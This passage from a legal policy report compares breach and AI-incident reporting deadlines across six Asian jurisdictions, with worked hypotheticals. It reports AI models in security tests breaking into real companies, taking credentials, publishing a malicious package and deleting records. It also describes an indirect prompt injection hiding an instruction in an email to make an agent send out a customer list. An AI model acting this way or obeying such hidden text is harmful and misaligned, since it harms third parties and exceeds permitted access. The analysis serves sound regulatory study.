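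The guide limits this advantage. An organisation that cannot establish the exact number should notify once it has reason to believe that at least 500 people are affected, and correct the figure later. If the second pharmacy's investigators estimated on 8 March that 550 to 700 customers were affected, the pharmacy's report would be due by 11 March, even if they had not finished counting.

AI makes it harder to count the people affected. Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 customers' records, and a researcher gets it to reproduce three of them. Three people are certainly affected, but anyone with the right prompt might extract many more records. The Act covers a breach that is "likely to be" of significant scale, so a cautious company would report it. Neither the Act nor the guide explains whether a flaw that could expose 50,000 people counts as a breach affecting 50,000 people.

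### What discourages a slow assessment

The report to the PDPC must give the date the organisation first became aware of the breach and a chronology of everything it did afterwards, including the assessment. A company that did nothing for three weeks would have to disclose the delay or lie about it. A late report must also give reasons for the lateness and supporting evidence.

According to the PDPC's *Marina Bay Sands Pte. Ltd* (2025), a decision about a casino resort, the maximum penalty since October 2022 has been 10 percent of annual turnover in Singapore for organisations with local turnover above S$10 million (about $7.7 million), and S$1 million for smaller ones. This maximum applies to both the notification duty and the duty to protect data. A company with S$200 million of local turnover could in theory owe S$20 million for late notice, whereas South Korea capped the fine for lateness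 at 30 million won when it penalised SK Telecom and Coupang. A foreign AI company that earns little in Singapore faces a lower maximum there.

The PDPC has been much milder in practice. Singapore Data Hub, which supplies sales software to small businesses, lost data on about 689,000 people to an intruder on 28 April 2024. The data probably appeared on a hacking forum on 6 May, and the company notified the PDPC on 10 June, 43 days after the intrusion. A second intruder emailed the company on 14 June, and the company notified the PDPC the next day. In *Singapore Data Hub Pte Ltd* (2025), the PDPC imposed a penalty of S$17,500 (about $13,500) for weak security and made no finding about the timing of either report.

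The first report may not have been late. The deadline depends on when the company learned of the theft and when it finished its assessment, and the decision gives neither date. Publishing these dates would show other companies how much time the PDPC considers reasonable.

Other companies reported much faster. The jeweller Goldheart became aware of its breach on 24 May 2023 and told the PDPC two days later, according to the PDPC's *Goldheart Jewelry Pte. Ltd* (2025). SESAMi found the ransomware on 13 August 2024 and reported it the next day. All of these decisions concerned weak security, so we can learn little from them about companies that assessed a breach slowly or wrongly decided that it was not notifiable.

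The PDPC sometimes learns of a breach from someone other than the company affected. In December 2023 it learned from an online news article that data on 336,759 customers of the travel agency Air Sino-Euro had been stolen. The agency's IT suppliers had found nothing suspicious and had reformatted three laptops, erasing the laptops' logs. The agency had no data protection officer at the time. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore PDPC fines travel agency for data breach* (2026) puts the fine at S$47,000 (about $36,000), for failings in security and accountability. In *Air Sino-Euro Associates Travel Pte. Ltd* (2025), the PDPC accepted that the agency had not known it was under attack, but warned that it would act against companies that deliberately delete evidence of a breach.

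### Hours for infrastructure and banks

The Cybersecurity Act requires owners of critical information infrastructure to report certain incidents to the Cyber Security Agency. Regulations under the Act give them two hours from becoming aware of an incident, with no separate period to assess whether they must report it.

This rule can apply to AI systems. According to the Singapore chapter of the guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (Lim, Alfred and colleagues, 2026), the authorities can designate a computer system that supports AI if an essential service depends on it and its loss would have a debilitating effect. Since amendments took effect on 31 October 2025, the system can be virtual and, in some cases, outside Singapore. The government could in principle designate an AI system hosted abroad if a hospital network relied on it to allocate emergency beds.

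Banks report to the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator. Its notice on technology risk gives a bank one hour from discovery to report an IT security incident or the failure of a critical system, if the event severely disrupts the bank's operations or materially affects its service to customers. The bank must also submit an analysis of the cause within 14 days. The rule also covers failures not caused by an attack, so if an AI fraud filter failed and blocked card payments across the country, the bank could have an hour to report it.

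These reports do not replace the one to the PDPC. Suppose an intruder uses a bank's AI assistant to take 2,000 customers' account numbers and shuts down online banking. If the bank discovers this at 09:00 on a Monday, it must notify MAS by 10:00. If it concludes on Tuesday that the data breach is notifiable, it must report to the PDPC by Friday.

| | Personal data breach | Critical infrastructure incident | Serious technology incident at a bank | Other AI incident |
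|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | PDPC, and individuals at risk of significant harm | Cyber Security Agency | MAS | No one in particular |
| Start of the clock | Assessment that the breach is notifiable | Awareness | Discovery | None |
| First deadline | 3 calendar days | 2 hours | 1 hour | None |
| Binding? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The shorter limits make sense where an outage can spread to other institutions within minutes. They also show that Singapore is willing to require a first report before all the facts are known.

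### What the AI frameworks ask for

None of these duties covers the June overdose. Singapore has no AI statute, so the only relevant text is advice.

The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI in May 2024 with the AI Verify Foundation, a body it set up to promote AI testing. Incident reporting is one of the nine areas the framework covers. According to Lim and colleagues, the framework recommends that organisations have internal processes for timely notification and remedy, and that they consider notifying the public and the government, depending on an incident's impact and how extensively AI was involved.

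By that standard, the pharmacy should probably tell the government about the overdose, since the harm was serious and the assistant's advice led directly to it. But the framework sets no deadline and prescribes no form, and a pharmacy that considered reporting and decided against it would have followed the framework's advice.

In January 2026, Singapore published another framework, for AI agents that carry out tasks with some independence. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do, make specific people accountable for it, and monitor it in use so they can intervene. Good monitoring would help a company notice that an agent was deleting files, but the framework does not require the company to tell anyone outside. The Cyber Security Agency's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems are also voluntary and focus on secure design.

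Since 20 July 2026, organisations have had to tell consumers explicitly, under PDPC guidance, when they use personal data to train or improve generative AI. Techgoondu's *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* (2026) notes that a model may expose such data, and that removing it afterwards can be difficult. Organisations can choose how to tell people, for example in an app or on a web page. Customers will learn before any incident that their records are in a model, which may help them recognise a leak. However, the guidance does not require a report when the model harms someone.

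### Should AI incident reports stay voluntary?

The government takes this approach partly because it generally prefers principles to detailed rules, so that companies can adapt as the technology changes. Lim and colleagues describe the 2024 framework as an attempt to deal with the risks of generative AI while supporting innovation. The framework also calls for proportionate reporting that balances full information against what is practical for companies. There is still no agreed definition of an AI incident serious enough to report. A bad definition could overwhelm officials with complaints about ordinary wrong answers, a problem that BSA, the software industry group, raised about South Korea's draft rule.

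Singapore's experience with personal data weakens this argument. Reporting a breach to the PDPC was voluntary before February 2021, and Parliament decided this was not enough. The new rules also had to define a vague idea, "significant harm", and did so with a list and a number. A similar rule for AI could start with deaths and hospital admissions, which are easier to recognise than damage to someone's reputation.

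Companies also have less reason to report an AI injury voluntarily than a data breach. The PDPC may reduce a company's penalty if it reported a breach voluntarily. No comparable penalty exists for failing to report the overdose, so the pharmacy would gain no such reduction by reporting it, and would face the same risk of a lawsuit as under India's proposed database. An outsider is also less likely to expose the incident. Stolen data often appears for sale online, which is how journalists found out about Air Sino-Euro, but a patient who took the wrong dose may never learn that other customers received the same advice.

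The case for caution is strongest against a broad duty like Vietnam's, which covers every AI system and sets no numerical threshold for significant harm. It is much weaker against a narrow duty to report deaths and serious injuries. Singapore could introduce a narrow duty that requires a preliminary report and sets a later deadline for establishing the cause, as MAS already does for banks.

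## Which AI failures do these laws miss?

The laws in the six jurisdictions mostly miss AI failures that involve neither a leak of personal data nor a cyberattack. Only Vietnam has a binding reporting duty broad enough to apply when an AI system gives fatal advice or wrongly refuses people a service. The laws cover leaks much better, although their thresholds exclude many small ones.

The table shows whether a company would have to report each of seven kinds of failure to an authority under the rules in force in December 2026. It assumes that the company is neither a bank nor an operator of critical infrastructure, and that the first three failures involve the names and email addresses of 300 people. "Guideline only" refers to South Korea's non-binding 24-hour report, which is meant for developers of the largest models.

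| Failure | Family of law | Vietnam | China | South Korea | Japan | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make an agent disclose customer records | Data protection, perhaps cybersecurity | Likely | Likely | Likely | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model reproduces personal data from its training set | Data protection | Unclear | Likely | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Likely |
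| Staff paste client data into an outside chatbot | Data protection | Likely | Unclear | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | Unclear |
| Advice contributes to a death | AI | Yes | Unlikely | Guideline only | No | No | No |
| A system wrongly refuses people a service | AI | Unclear | No | Guideline only | No | No | No |
| A hacker steals a model's weights | Cybersecurity | Likely | Unclear | Yes | No | No | Yes |
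| An agent enters another company's systems in a test: report by the company it entered | Cybersecurity | Likely | Unlikely | Yes | No | No | Likely |
| The same event: report by the company running the test | AI | Unclear | No | Guideline only | No | No | Unclear |

### Two ordinary leaks at AI companies

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some paying subscribers other people's details. From 17:00 to 02:00 South Korean time, users could see names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards, according to Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*. OpenAI traced the leak to redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to keep temporary copies of user information, so the language model did not cause it. OpenAI told the affected users that their payment details might have been exposed.

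South Korea's data regulator, the PIPC, opened an investigation on its own initiative that month after seeing OpenAI's notice and press reports. It counted 687 affected users in South Korea. The Korea Times' *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users* (2023) reports a fine of 3.6 million won, about $4 per user. The PIPC announced the fine on 27 July 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Personal Information Protection Commission ruling in an investigation into OpenAI* gives 26 July, which may be the date of the decision.

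The PIPC fined OpenAI only for failing to report within 24 hours. It imposed no penalty for weak security because, according to Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI*, it did not find enough evidence that OpenAI had neglected its duty to protect the data. It also recommended improvements.

Under South Korea's current rules, OpenAI might not have to report this leak to the regulator. The leak affected 687 South Korean users, which is below the threshold of 1,000 if only South Korean users count. The data included no health records or official identifiers, and the cause was a bug rather than an illegal intrusion. OpenAI would still have to tell the 687 people within 72 hours.

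The other jurisdictions would differ on whether a leak of the same details about 687 of their own residents must be reported. Singapore would require a report because its threshold is 500. India would require one within six hours, whatever the number. Japan probably would not, because the number is below 1,001 and the last four digits and expiry date of a card are not enough to make a purchase. In Vietnam, it would depend on whether a bug in outside software counts as a violation of the data protection rules when the company's security was otherwise adequate.

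In January 2025, the cybersecurity firm Wiz scanned the public web addresses of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and found a database that outsiders could query. According to CPO Magazine, it held over a million log entries dating from 6 January, including readable chat histories and API keys, the credentials that programs use to connect to a service. An attacker could have taken full control of the database. Wiz saw no clear sign of abuse, but the database was so easy to find that somebody else may have found it first.

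Whether this exposure was reportable depends on whether the law requires proof of theft. Article 57 of China's Personal Information Protection Law covers leaks that may have happened, so DeepSeek probably had to notify the authorities and its users, though the law sets no deadline in hours. China's four-hour rule was not yet in force. It might not apply to such a leak today either, because its threshold is one million people and a million log entries can come from far fewer. If each user generated 20 entries, the database would cover 50,000 people, or 5 percent of the threshold. In Japan, one exposed chat about a named person's diagnosis would be enough to require a report.

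### When the AI system gives the data away

An AI agent that reads emails or web pages can take instructions from them. Suppose a criminal emails the pharmacy and adds, in white text on a white background, an instruction for any AI system reading the message to send the customer list to an outside address. A human sees a normal email, but the pharmacy's agent follows the hidden instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection and regularly find flaws that allow it. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Noma found one in Google's Gemini that could expose corporate data, and Google confirmed Noma's account and fixed the flaw. SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) describes three more in other parts of Gemini, which the security company Tenable found and Google also fixed.

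Once the records leave the pharmacy, data protection law applies in all six jurisdictions. If the list has 300 names and email addresses, Japan requires a report because the sender had a wrongful purpose. Singapore requires one only if the leak is likely to cause someone significant harm. South Korea requires one if the criminal gained illegal access to the pharmacy's systems. In this case the criminal never logged in, and the agent used permissions the pharmacy had given it. A regulator would probably still treat the deception as illegal access, since otherwise a thief could avoid the rule by having the agent fetch the data. As with the March leak, Vietnam and South Korea might also treat this as a cybersecurity incident.

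If researchers find a flaw in an AI product before any criminal uses it, these laws usually don't require anyone to report it. The main possible exceptions are China's 24-hour rule for serious flaws and South Korea's duty to warn people of a possible leak. Companies that use the product would depend on the supplier for the facts, because customers generally can't see how the flaw works or whether anyone has used it.

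A model can also disclose personal data without anyone's hidden instructions, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot for examples of email signatures and receives the real names, addresses and phone numbers of 300 people. The developer has disclosed personal data, but several things make the legal position unclear:

- **The number of people.** Where the regulator's threshold depends on numbers, as it does for contact details in South Korea, Japan and Singapore, the developer has to decide whether to count the 300 people in the output or everyone whose details the model might reproduce.
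- **The source.** Much training data comes from public web pages. India's data protection Act, for example, does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, so its breach rules will not cover those details when they start in May 2027.
- **The end of the breach.** A company can close an exposed database in minutes. A filter can block the chatbot's answer, but the data stays in the model, and a differently worded request may still extract it.

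In Vietnam, training an AI system on personal data could itself be the reportable violation, as with the pharmacy's prescription records. Article 7 of the AI Law, as translated in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also forbids training AI systems on data in ways that break personal data law.

A company can accidentally give client data to an AI supplier when its staff paste that data into an outside chatbot. Suppose an employee of an accounting firm copies a table of 300 clients into a free chatbot to sort it. If the firm had a contract with the chatbot company, that company would be its data processor and the transfer could be lawful. Without a contract, the firm has disclosed client data to a company that may keep it and train on it.

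In Vietnam, the employee's sharing of the data is probably a violation that the firm must report if it could harm the clients. In Singapore, it is an unauthorised disclosure to an outsider, but with only 300 people affected, the firm does not have to report it unless significant harm is likely. Japan's guidelines do not treat deliberate sharing as a leak, though here the employee, rather than the firm, chose to share the data. In China and India, it is unclear whether data has "leaked" when it has reached only one supplier, whose staff may never look at it.

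The firm will often not know that it happened, because the employee has little reason to mention it and the firm's own systems work normally. Almost every deadline in the six jurisdictions starts when a company becomes aware of an event or finishes assessing it, so these deadlines would not start.

### Deaths and wrongful refusals

The reporting duties would be the same if the pharmacy customer who doubled the dose of blood thinner had died rather than been injured. Only Vietnam would clearly require a report, while South Korea's guidelines would call for one only from the developer of a high-performance model.

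In Vietnam, the word "causes" makes the duty hard to apply. The patient may have had a weak heart, and a doctor may have missed an earlier warning. The company cannot wait for a court to decide the cause before it reports. But it can only report if it hears of the death, and the family may not know about the chatbot. A complaint to the authorities is another route, because Article 10 of the AI Law allows them to inspect even low-risk systems after an incident or complaint.

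Wrongful refusals are harder to detect than deaths. Suppose a lender's AI system misreads the income on scanned payslips and wrongly rejects 1,000 of 20,000 applicants. Each of them sees a single rejection and has little reason to suspect a fault. The lender will find the problem only if it compares the system's decisions with correct ones. Because the incident didn't clearly happen at any one moment, a notification deadline has no obvious start.

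Vietnam's decree covers serious infringement of people's "lawful rights and interests". That would fit a system that wrongly denied people a benefit they were legally entitled to. It fits the lender's case less well, because nobody has a general right to a loan, although the refusals may have cost applicants a home. The draft South Korean notice would cover risks to fundamental rights, which might include discrimination, but again only for the largest models.

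Data protection law could sometimes cover AI failures it wasn't written for. From May 2027, if the lender's system writes the wrong income into customers' files, the lender may have to report it in India as an unauthorised alteration of personal data. The lender will have nothing to report if the system records the income correctly but then scores it wrongly, even though the applicants are refused either way.

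### Stolen models

Someone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can run the model without the developer's permission and try to remove its safeguards. Data protection law covers the theft only if the thief also takes personal data or the weights contain memorised personal data, so any duty to report it usually has to come from cybersecurity law.

If a hacker stole a model's weights, the developer would have six hours to report it in India, whose list of reportable incidents covers attacks on AI systems. In South Korea, the developer of an online AI service would have 24 hours, but it is less clear that an employee who copied the weights to a personal drive would count as an intruder. Japan and Singapore require reports of attacks mainly from operators of essential infrastructure, and an AI developer is not one by default.

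Under China's rule, the theft is reportable if it causes a direct economic loss of at least RMB 5 million (about $700,000). If a rival steals a copy of a model that a company spent RMB 200 million training, the company still has the model, so its direct loss may be only the cost of the investigation and repairs. The sales it loses to the rival over the next year could be far larger, but officials might treat them as indirect losses.

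Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without accessing the file. In February 2026 Google disclosed that "commercially motivated" actors had tried to clone Gemini by collecting its answers, in one case by prompting it more than 100,000 times in various non-English languages (Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026)). Google regards this as theft of intellectual property. Such cloning attempts could count as "suspicious activity" affecting an AI application under India's list, but the other five jurisdictions probably would not treat them as incidents, since nobody broke into a system.

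### Agents that enter real companies during tests

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. All three had used the testing company Irregular. In Anthropic's tests, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. A configuration error gave the test machines internet access they should not have had.

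Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the fictional company in one exercise shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In a third exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

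In July, Anthropic described the events as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, it had found a fourth case, from January, and judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Its later account of the Opus 4.7 case also includes a bulk download of user data and deleted records. A report filed in July would have needed a substantial correction.

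Google's three cases happened in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Gemini repeatedly tried passwords in one test and found exposed login details in public repositories in two others. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Meta confirmed one case in August. Its model had altered the other company's internal environment, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters (2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*).

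If one of the companies had been in South Korea and had run an online service, it would have had 24 hours to report the intrusion, even if the agent took nothing. An Indian company would probably have had to report it within six hours, although CERT-In's FAQs might exempt a minor intrusion from that deadline. In China, a short intrusion into an ordinary company would rarely reach the reporting thresholds. In Japan and Singapore, the company would usually have to report only if the agent had reached personal data.

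Japan's rule would be difficult to apply if an AI system broke into a company's network during a test. A company must report a leak of a few hundred ordinary customer records if someone may have had a wrongful purpose. If the company discovered the intrusion itself, it would look like a crime, so the company would have to report it. If the company first heard from the AI developer that a test had gone wrong, it could argue that nobody had a wrongful purpose and that it didn't have to report the leak.

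These duties all depend on the company knowing about the intrusion. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified the incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday 27 July. The 24-hour deadline for a South Korean company told that Monday morning would have fallen on Tuesday morning, some three months after the earliest intrusion. None of the six jurisdictions clearly requires an AI developer to tell a company whose systems it has entered, so the start of the deadline can depend on whether the developer chooses to do so.

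The developer's own duty to a regulator is weaker still, though Vietnam comes closest to imposing one. The October 2025 draft of its AI Law, published by the National Assembly, excluded purely internal testing, but the enacted law dropped that exclusion and covers research and development. Its definition of a developer also includes someone who tests a system. But a serious incident must occur "during the operation" of the system, and a developer could argue that a test before release is not operation. The stronger argument may be that such a test can count, because a model that is breaking into a company is plainly operating. If the test took place in the United States, it would also be unclear whether it was an AI activity "in Vietnam".

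European law is clearer in at least one case. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July was reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be.

### Does other law fill the gap?

One view is that notification law does not need to cover every AI failure, because other laws already deal with the harm. The family of a patient who died can sue the pharmacy, and rejected borrowers can complain to a consumer or financial regulator. Damages can also far exceed a fine for late notice, which was 3.6 million won for OpenAI. Under Vietnam's AI rules, a deployer of a high-risk system may owe compensation even if it was not at fault. Viet An Law notes that companies using the government's supervised testing scheme for systems that directly threaten life must also hold liability insurance or an equivalent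 guarantee.

This works best when one person has suffered a serious injury and knows what caused it, so it works poorly for the lender's 1,000 rejected applicants, who each lost something but have no reason to sue. Product law also has other gaps. Japan's Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers and importers to report serious accidents within 10 days, but it was written for goods such as heaters and batteries. Japan's Product Liability Act covers manufactured or processed movable property, which may not include a chatbot on a website. If an authority classed a dosing assistant as a medical device, the company would face the stricter safety rules for devices, but a general-purpose chatbot is usually not classed as one.

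The other view is that regulators cannot see a pattern unless someone reports the individual cases to them. The test intrusions support this. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed. One supplier's mistakes therefore affected several developers over several months, and no authority could connect the cases. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on Meta's case, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), because Meta made a statement. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called that statement brief and vague. Google learned of its cases at the end of July and told the three companies affected, but considered public disclosure unnecessary (The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026)).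 It confirmed the cases on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them.

A reporting duty would not have caught the first intrusion in January, because Anthropic did not find it until August. But disclosure can lead other companies to look for incidents of their own. OpenAI disclosed its Hugging Face incident on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to begin a review two days later. By the next day, Anthropic had found three cases.

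That disclosure was voluntary, so it can also support the argument that companies will share what matters without a law. Google's decision is stronger evidence against that argument, because voluntary disclosure fails when a company decides that an event is not worth mentioning. In August, a US Senate letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations covering tests of the most advanced models. In the six Asian jurisdictions, a narrower rule would fix the most obvious problem by requiring a developer whose agent enters someone else's system to tell the owner and one authority within a fixed time. The owner could then secure its systems and meet its own reporting duties, which at present may not start for months.

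## How do the different deadlines shape a multinational company's response?

When an attacker steals personal data through an AI system, most of the laws apply at once. A company operating in all six jurisdictions may have to file eight first reports within five days, the earliest due four hours after it detects the attack. The short deadlines are manageable because regulators generally accept an incomplete first report. Keeping the reports consistent and moving the evidence between countries is harder.

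### One attack, eight reports

Suppose a food-delivery firm has its head office in Singapore and a subsidiary in each of the other five countries. Customers get help from an AI agent that carries the firm's name. At 09:00 Singapore time on Monday 7 December 2026, the security team detects that an attacker has made the agent disclose customers' names, phone numbers and bank account numbers. The breach affects 1.2 million customers in China, 200,000 in India, 40,000 in South Korea, 20,000 in Vietnam, 1,500 in Japan and 600 in Singapore.

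The table applies if the firm has these figures from the start, confirms the attack at once, and decides the same day that Singapore's law requires a report. "Likely" marks a report that depends on a legal judgment.

| Report | Recipient | Start of the clock | Limit | Due, Singapore time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: cybersecurity incident | Provincial office of the CAC, and the police | Awareness | 4 hours | Monday 7 December, 13:00 |
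| India: cyber incident | CERT-In | Noticing | 6 hours | Monday 7 December, 15:00 |
| South Korea: intrusion (likely) | Ministry of Science and ICT or KISA | Learning of it | 24 hours | Tuesday 8 December, 09:00 |
| South Korea: personal data leak | PIPC or KISA, and the 40,000 people | Learning of it | 72 hours | Thursday 10 December, 09:00 |
| Vietnam: personal data violation | Ministry of Public Security | Discovery | 72 hours | Thursday 10 December, 09:00 |
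| Vietnam: AI incident (likely) | Ministry of Science and Technology | Probably confirmation | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise five working days | Thursday 10 December, 09:00, or Monday 14 December |
| Singapore: personal data breach | PDPC, and the 600 people | Assessment | 3 calendar days | Thursday 10 December, end of day |
| Japan: preliminary report | Personal Information Protection Commission | Awareness | About 3 to 5 days, counting Monday | Between Wednesday 9 and Friday 11 December |
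| China: personal data leak | CAC, and the 1.2 million people | Leak or possible leak | None in hours | No fixed time |
| India: personal data breach (**not yet in force**) | Data Protection Board, and the 200,000 people | Becoming aware | Without delay, with details in 72 hours | Nothing due before 13 May 2027 |

India's deadline is 12:30 Indian time, so a Mumbai office that read "15:00" as local time would file two and a half hours late.

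Of the two "likely" reports, South Korea's is required if deceiving an AI agent counts as hacking, and Vietnam's if the theft of 20,000 people's bank details counts as significant damage. With so many victims, filing both makes more sense than disputing either point. Vietnam's cybersecurity rules may require a ninth report, with a separate deadline.

The firm must also follow up on its first reports. In China, it must add any details missing from its first report as soon as it has them, and a review is due 30 days after it finishes handling the incident. If it reports the AI incident in Vietnam on Thursday 10 December, the results of the remedial work are due by 25 December. Japan's final report is due on 4 February 2027.

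Singapore has the most flexible deadline on paper. If the firm took the full 30 days that the PDPC's guide allows for an assessment, its report would be due on about 9 January. But it could not use that time, because it had to count victims by country on Monday to grade the incident for China. Once it knows that the attacker took the bank details of 600 people in Singapore, it has little left to assess. A short deadline in one country can therefore bring forward a longer one in another.

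Real cases can involve many more authorities. Pinsent Masons' *Cathay Pacific case shows data breach reporting challenges* reports that the Hong Kong airline gave details of its 2018 data breach to 27 authorities in 15 jurisdictions. Financial regulators and stock exchanges, as well as data protection authorities, can require disclosure.

Overlapping deadlines also occur outside Asia. *Defragmenting international cybersecurity regulations* (Evans and Noro, 2026) describes how a bank in the EU could have to report one breach to the financial supervisor within four hours of classifying it as major, warn the national cyber response team within 24 hours, and report to the data protection authority within 72 hours. Companies operating across the six Asian jurisdictions must also deal with separate languages and legal systems.

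### What changes if the facts change

If the attacker had taken data on 900,000 people in China instead of 1.2 million, the incident would fall below China's one-million threshold. According to *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (Huld, 2025) and most of the legal guides, such an incident needs no report under the four-hour rule. The firm's earliest deadline would therefore probably be India's, at 15:00.

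That gives the firm two more hours, but it shouldn't rely on them. If the true number of victims were 12 percent higher than the first count, it would exceed one million. The incident also qualifies if it causes a direct economic loss of RMB 5 million, which is less than RMB 6 for each of the 900,000 victims. If the cost of calls, letters and reimbursed fraud counts as direct loss, the firm could pass that threshold within days. In any case, China's personal data law would require it to notify the authorities and the victims.

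Having fewer victims in Singapore, Japan or South Korea would change much less. If the attacker had taken data on only 400 people in Singapore, the firm would still have to report, because Singapore treats the exposure of names with bank account numbers as significant harm. With 900 victims in Japan or South Korea, the firm would be below both countries' thresholds of about 1,000 people, but it would probably still have to report because the theft was deliberate, and the number of victims matters most when a breach is accidental.

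Suppose instead that, without any attack or leak, the agent wrongly tells customers with peanut allergies that a dish is safe, and one customer in each country ends up in hospital. The firm learns of all six cases at 09:00 on Monday. Only Vietnam clearly requires a report under its data protection, cybersecurity or AI law. The report would be due at 09:00 on Thursday if the incident is urgent, or otherwise on the following Monday. China's rule on illegal content might also apply, and food safety or consumer rules could impose further duties.

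The number of reports falls from eight to one, although six people are in hospital. The ministry in Hanoi might hear of only one of the six cases the firm knows about, and it would learn that the fault is regional only if the firm chose to mention the others.

### Working to the shortest deadline

Companies used to manage the disclosure of a global breach from the United States or Britain. ITWeb's *Land of the rising breach notifications* (2025) reports that, according to Sunitha Chalam, a partner at the advisory firm Brunswick in Singapore, disclosures now tend to start in Asia because regulators in China and South Korea allow so little time. The disclosures then move through the Middle East and Europe and end in the United States. This is one adviser's experience, but it fits the timetable above.

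Chalam names South Korea, not China, as the country that currently sets the pace. One plausible reason is that China's four-hour report goes only to officials, while South Korea also requires a notice to every victim within 72 hours. The food-delivery firm therefore has to report to Chinese officials by 13:00 on Monday and notify 40,000 South Koreans by 09:00 on Thursday. It must be ready for public attention by then, because some recipients will post the notice online. Customers in Vietnam may read about the breach there, although Vietnamese law does not require the firm to tell them. Notifying all customers on the same day would be easier than explaining to the Vietnamese customers why they were not told.

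A company that has never rehearsed its response will struggle to meet a four-hour limit. CMS's *The Cyber Continuum* (2026), a survey of 400 business leaders in Europe, Asia Pacific and the Middle East, found that 64 percent were very confident about their preparations, but only 40 percent had simulated a breach in the past year. In HSF Kramer's *Asia Pacific businesses vulnerable to escalating cyber-threats*, 69 percent of the legal leaders surveyed said it would take an attack to make their organisation meaningfully improve its data risk management. Both surveys come from law firms, which sell advice on this subject and so have an interest in finding companies unprepared. The CMS figures are still hard to dismiss, because they compare the leaders' confidence with what their companies had done.

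The time of detection also matters. If the security team had detected the attack at 23:00 on a Friday, China's report would have been due at 03:00 on Saturday and India's at 05:00. A firm that needs its chief lawyer in Singapore to approve every filing would have to reach that person twice overnight. It is safer to agree the wording of a first report in advance and authorise the staff on duty to file it.

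Regulators accept estimates and incomplete facts at first, which makes the deadlines easier to meet. The firm's main technical difficulty is counting victims by country within a few hours. It can do this only if the AI agent's logs record both the text of its conversations and which customer files it opened.

It is usually better for the firm to prepare all the reports on Monday, file the urgent ones, and send the others a day or so before they are due. South Korea's intrusion report can't wait, and the firm should not leave Japan's until Friday. Filing everywhere at 13:00 on Monday would remove the risk of missing a deadline, but every regulator would receive the version with the fewest facts, and the firm would have to correct all eight reports instead of two or three. An early report may also invite a wider inquiry, as DLA Piper warns about China.

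### One core report, with national annexes

The regulators mostly want the same facts: what happened, when, whose data was affected, and what the company has done about it. A firm can write these once and attach a short annex for each country. Evans and Noro argue that regulators should take a similar approach, with a shared base form and optional national fields. Without a shared form, they write, companies keep separate compliance teams or hire local contractors, and errors arise as staff translate internal records into each regulator's format.

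| Jurisdiction | What the annex has to add |
|---|---|
| China | Level of severity, direct loss, likely development, leads for tracing the attacker, state of the evidence |
| India | Which of the 20 listed types of incident occurred, and the system logs |
| South Korea | For victims: how to limit the damage, claim compensation and reach the responsible department |
| Vietnam | For the data report, the violation and the harm it may cause; for the AI report, the remedial work |
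| Japan | Any further harm and the plan to prevent a repeat |
| Singapore | When the firm first became aware, a chronology since then, and the grounds for not telling victims if it does not plan to |

The logs for India's report may take more work than the rest of it. Linklaters' *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations* lists the examples in CERT-In's FAQs, which include logs from firewalls, databases, web and mail servers, and remote access systems. The list is not exhaustive, and for an AI agent, the useful records would probably also include the agent's instructions and every request it made to the customer database.

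The annexes need someone who works in the local language. In China's report, the company has to explain how it has preserved the scene of the incident. China Law Library's English translation calls this item "Environmental protection at the incident site". A firm in Singapore working only from that translation might spend part of its four hours looking for environmental damage to report.

English-language comparisons of the rules can mislead too. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute report *Curbing the cost of cybersecurity fragmentation* (Hogeveen, Priyandita and Corera, 2025) states that Japan allows 30 to 60 days to assess whether notification is necessary. As its own table shows, those are the limits for the final report, and the preliminary report is due within days. A company should check its timetable against each law before an incident and again whenever a law changes, because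 Vietnam, South Korea and China have all changed their rules since the autumn of 2025.

Vietnam and South Korea already require some foreign AI companies to have a local contact or representative. Even where no law requires one, a firm needs someone who can register on a portal, file a report through a Chinese messaging app, or answer a regulator's phone call at 20:00. A subsidiary's general manager can fill this role if they know the response plan. The firm should also name a deputy, since an attack could happen during a holiday such as Lunar New Year.

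### Making AI vendors report upstream

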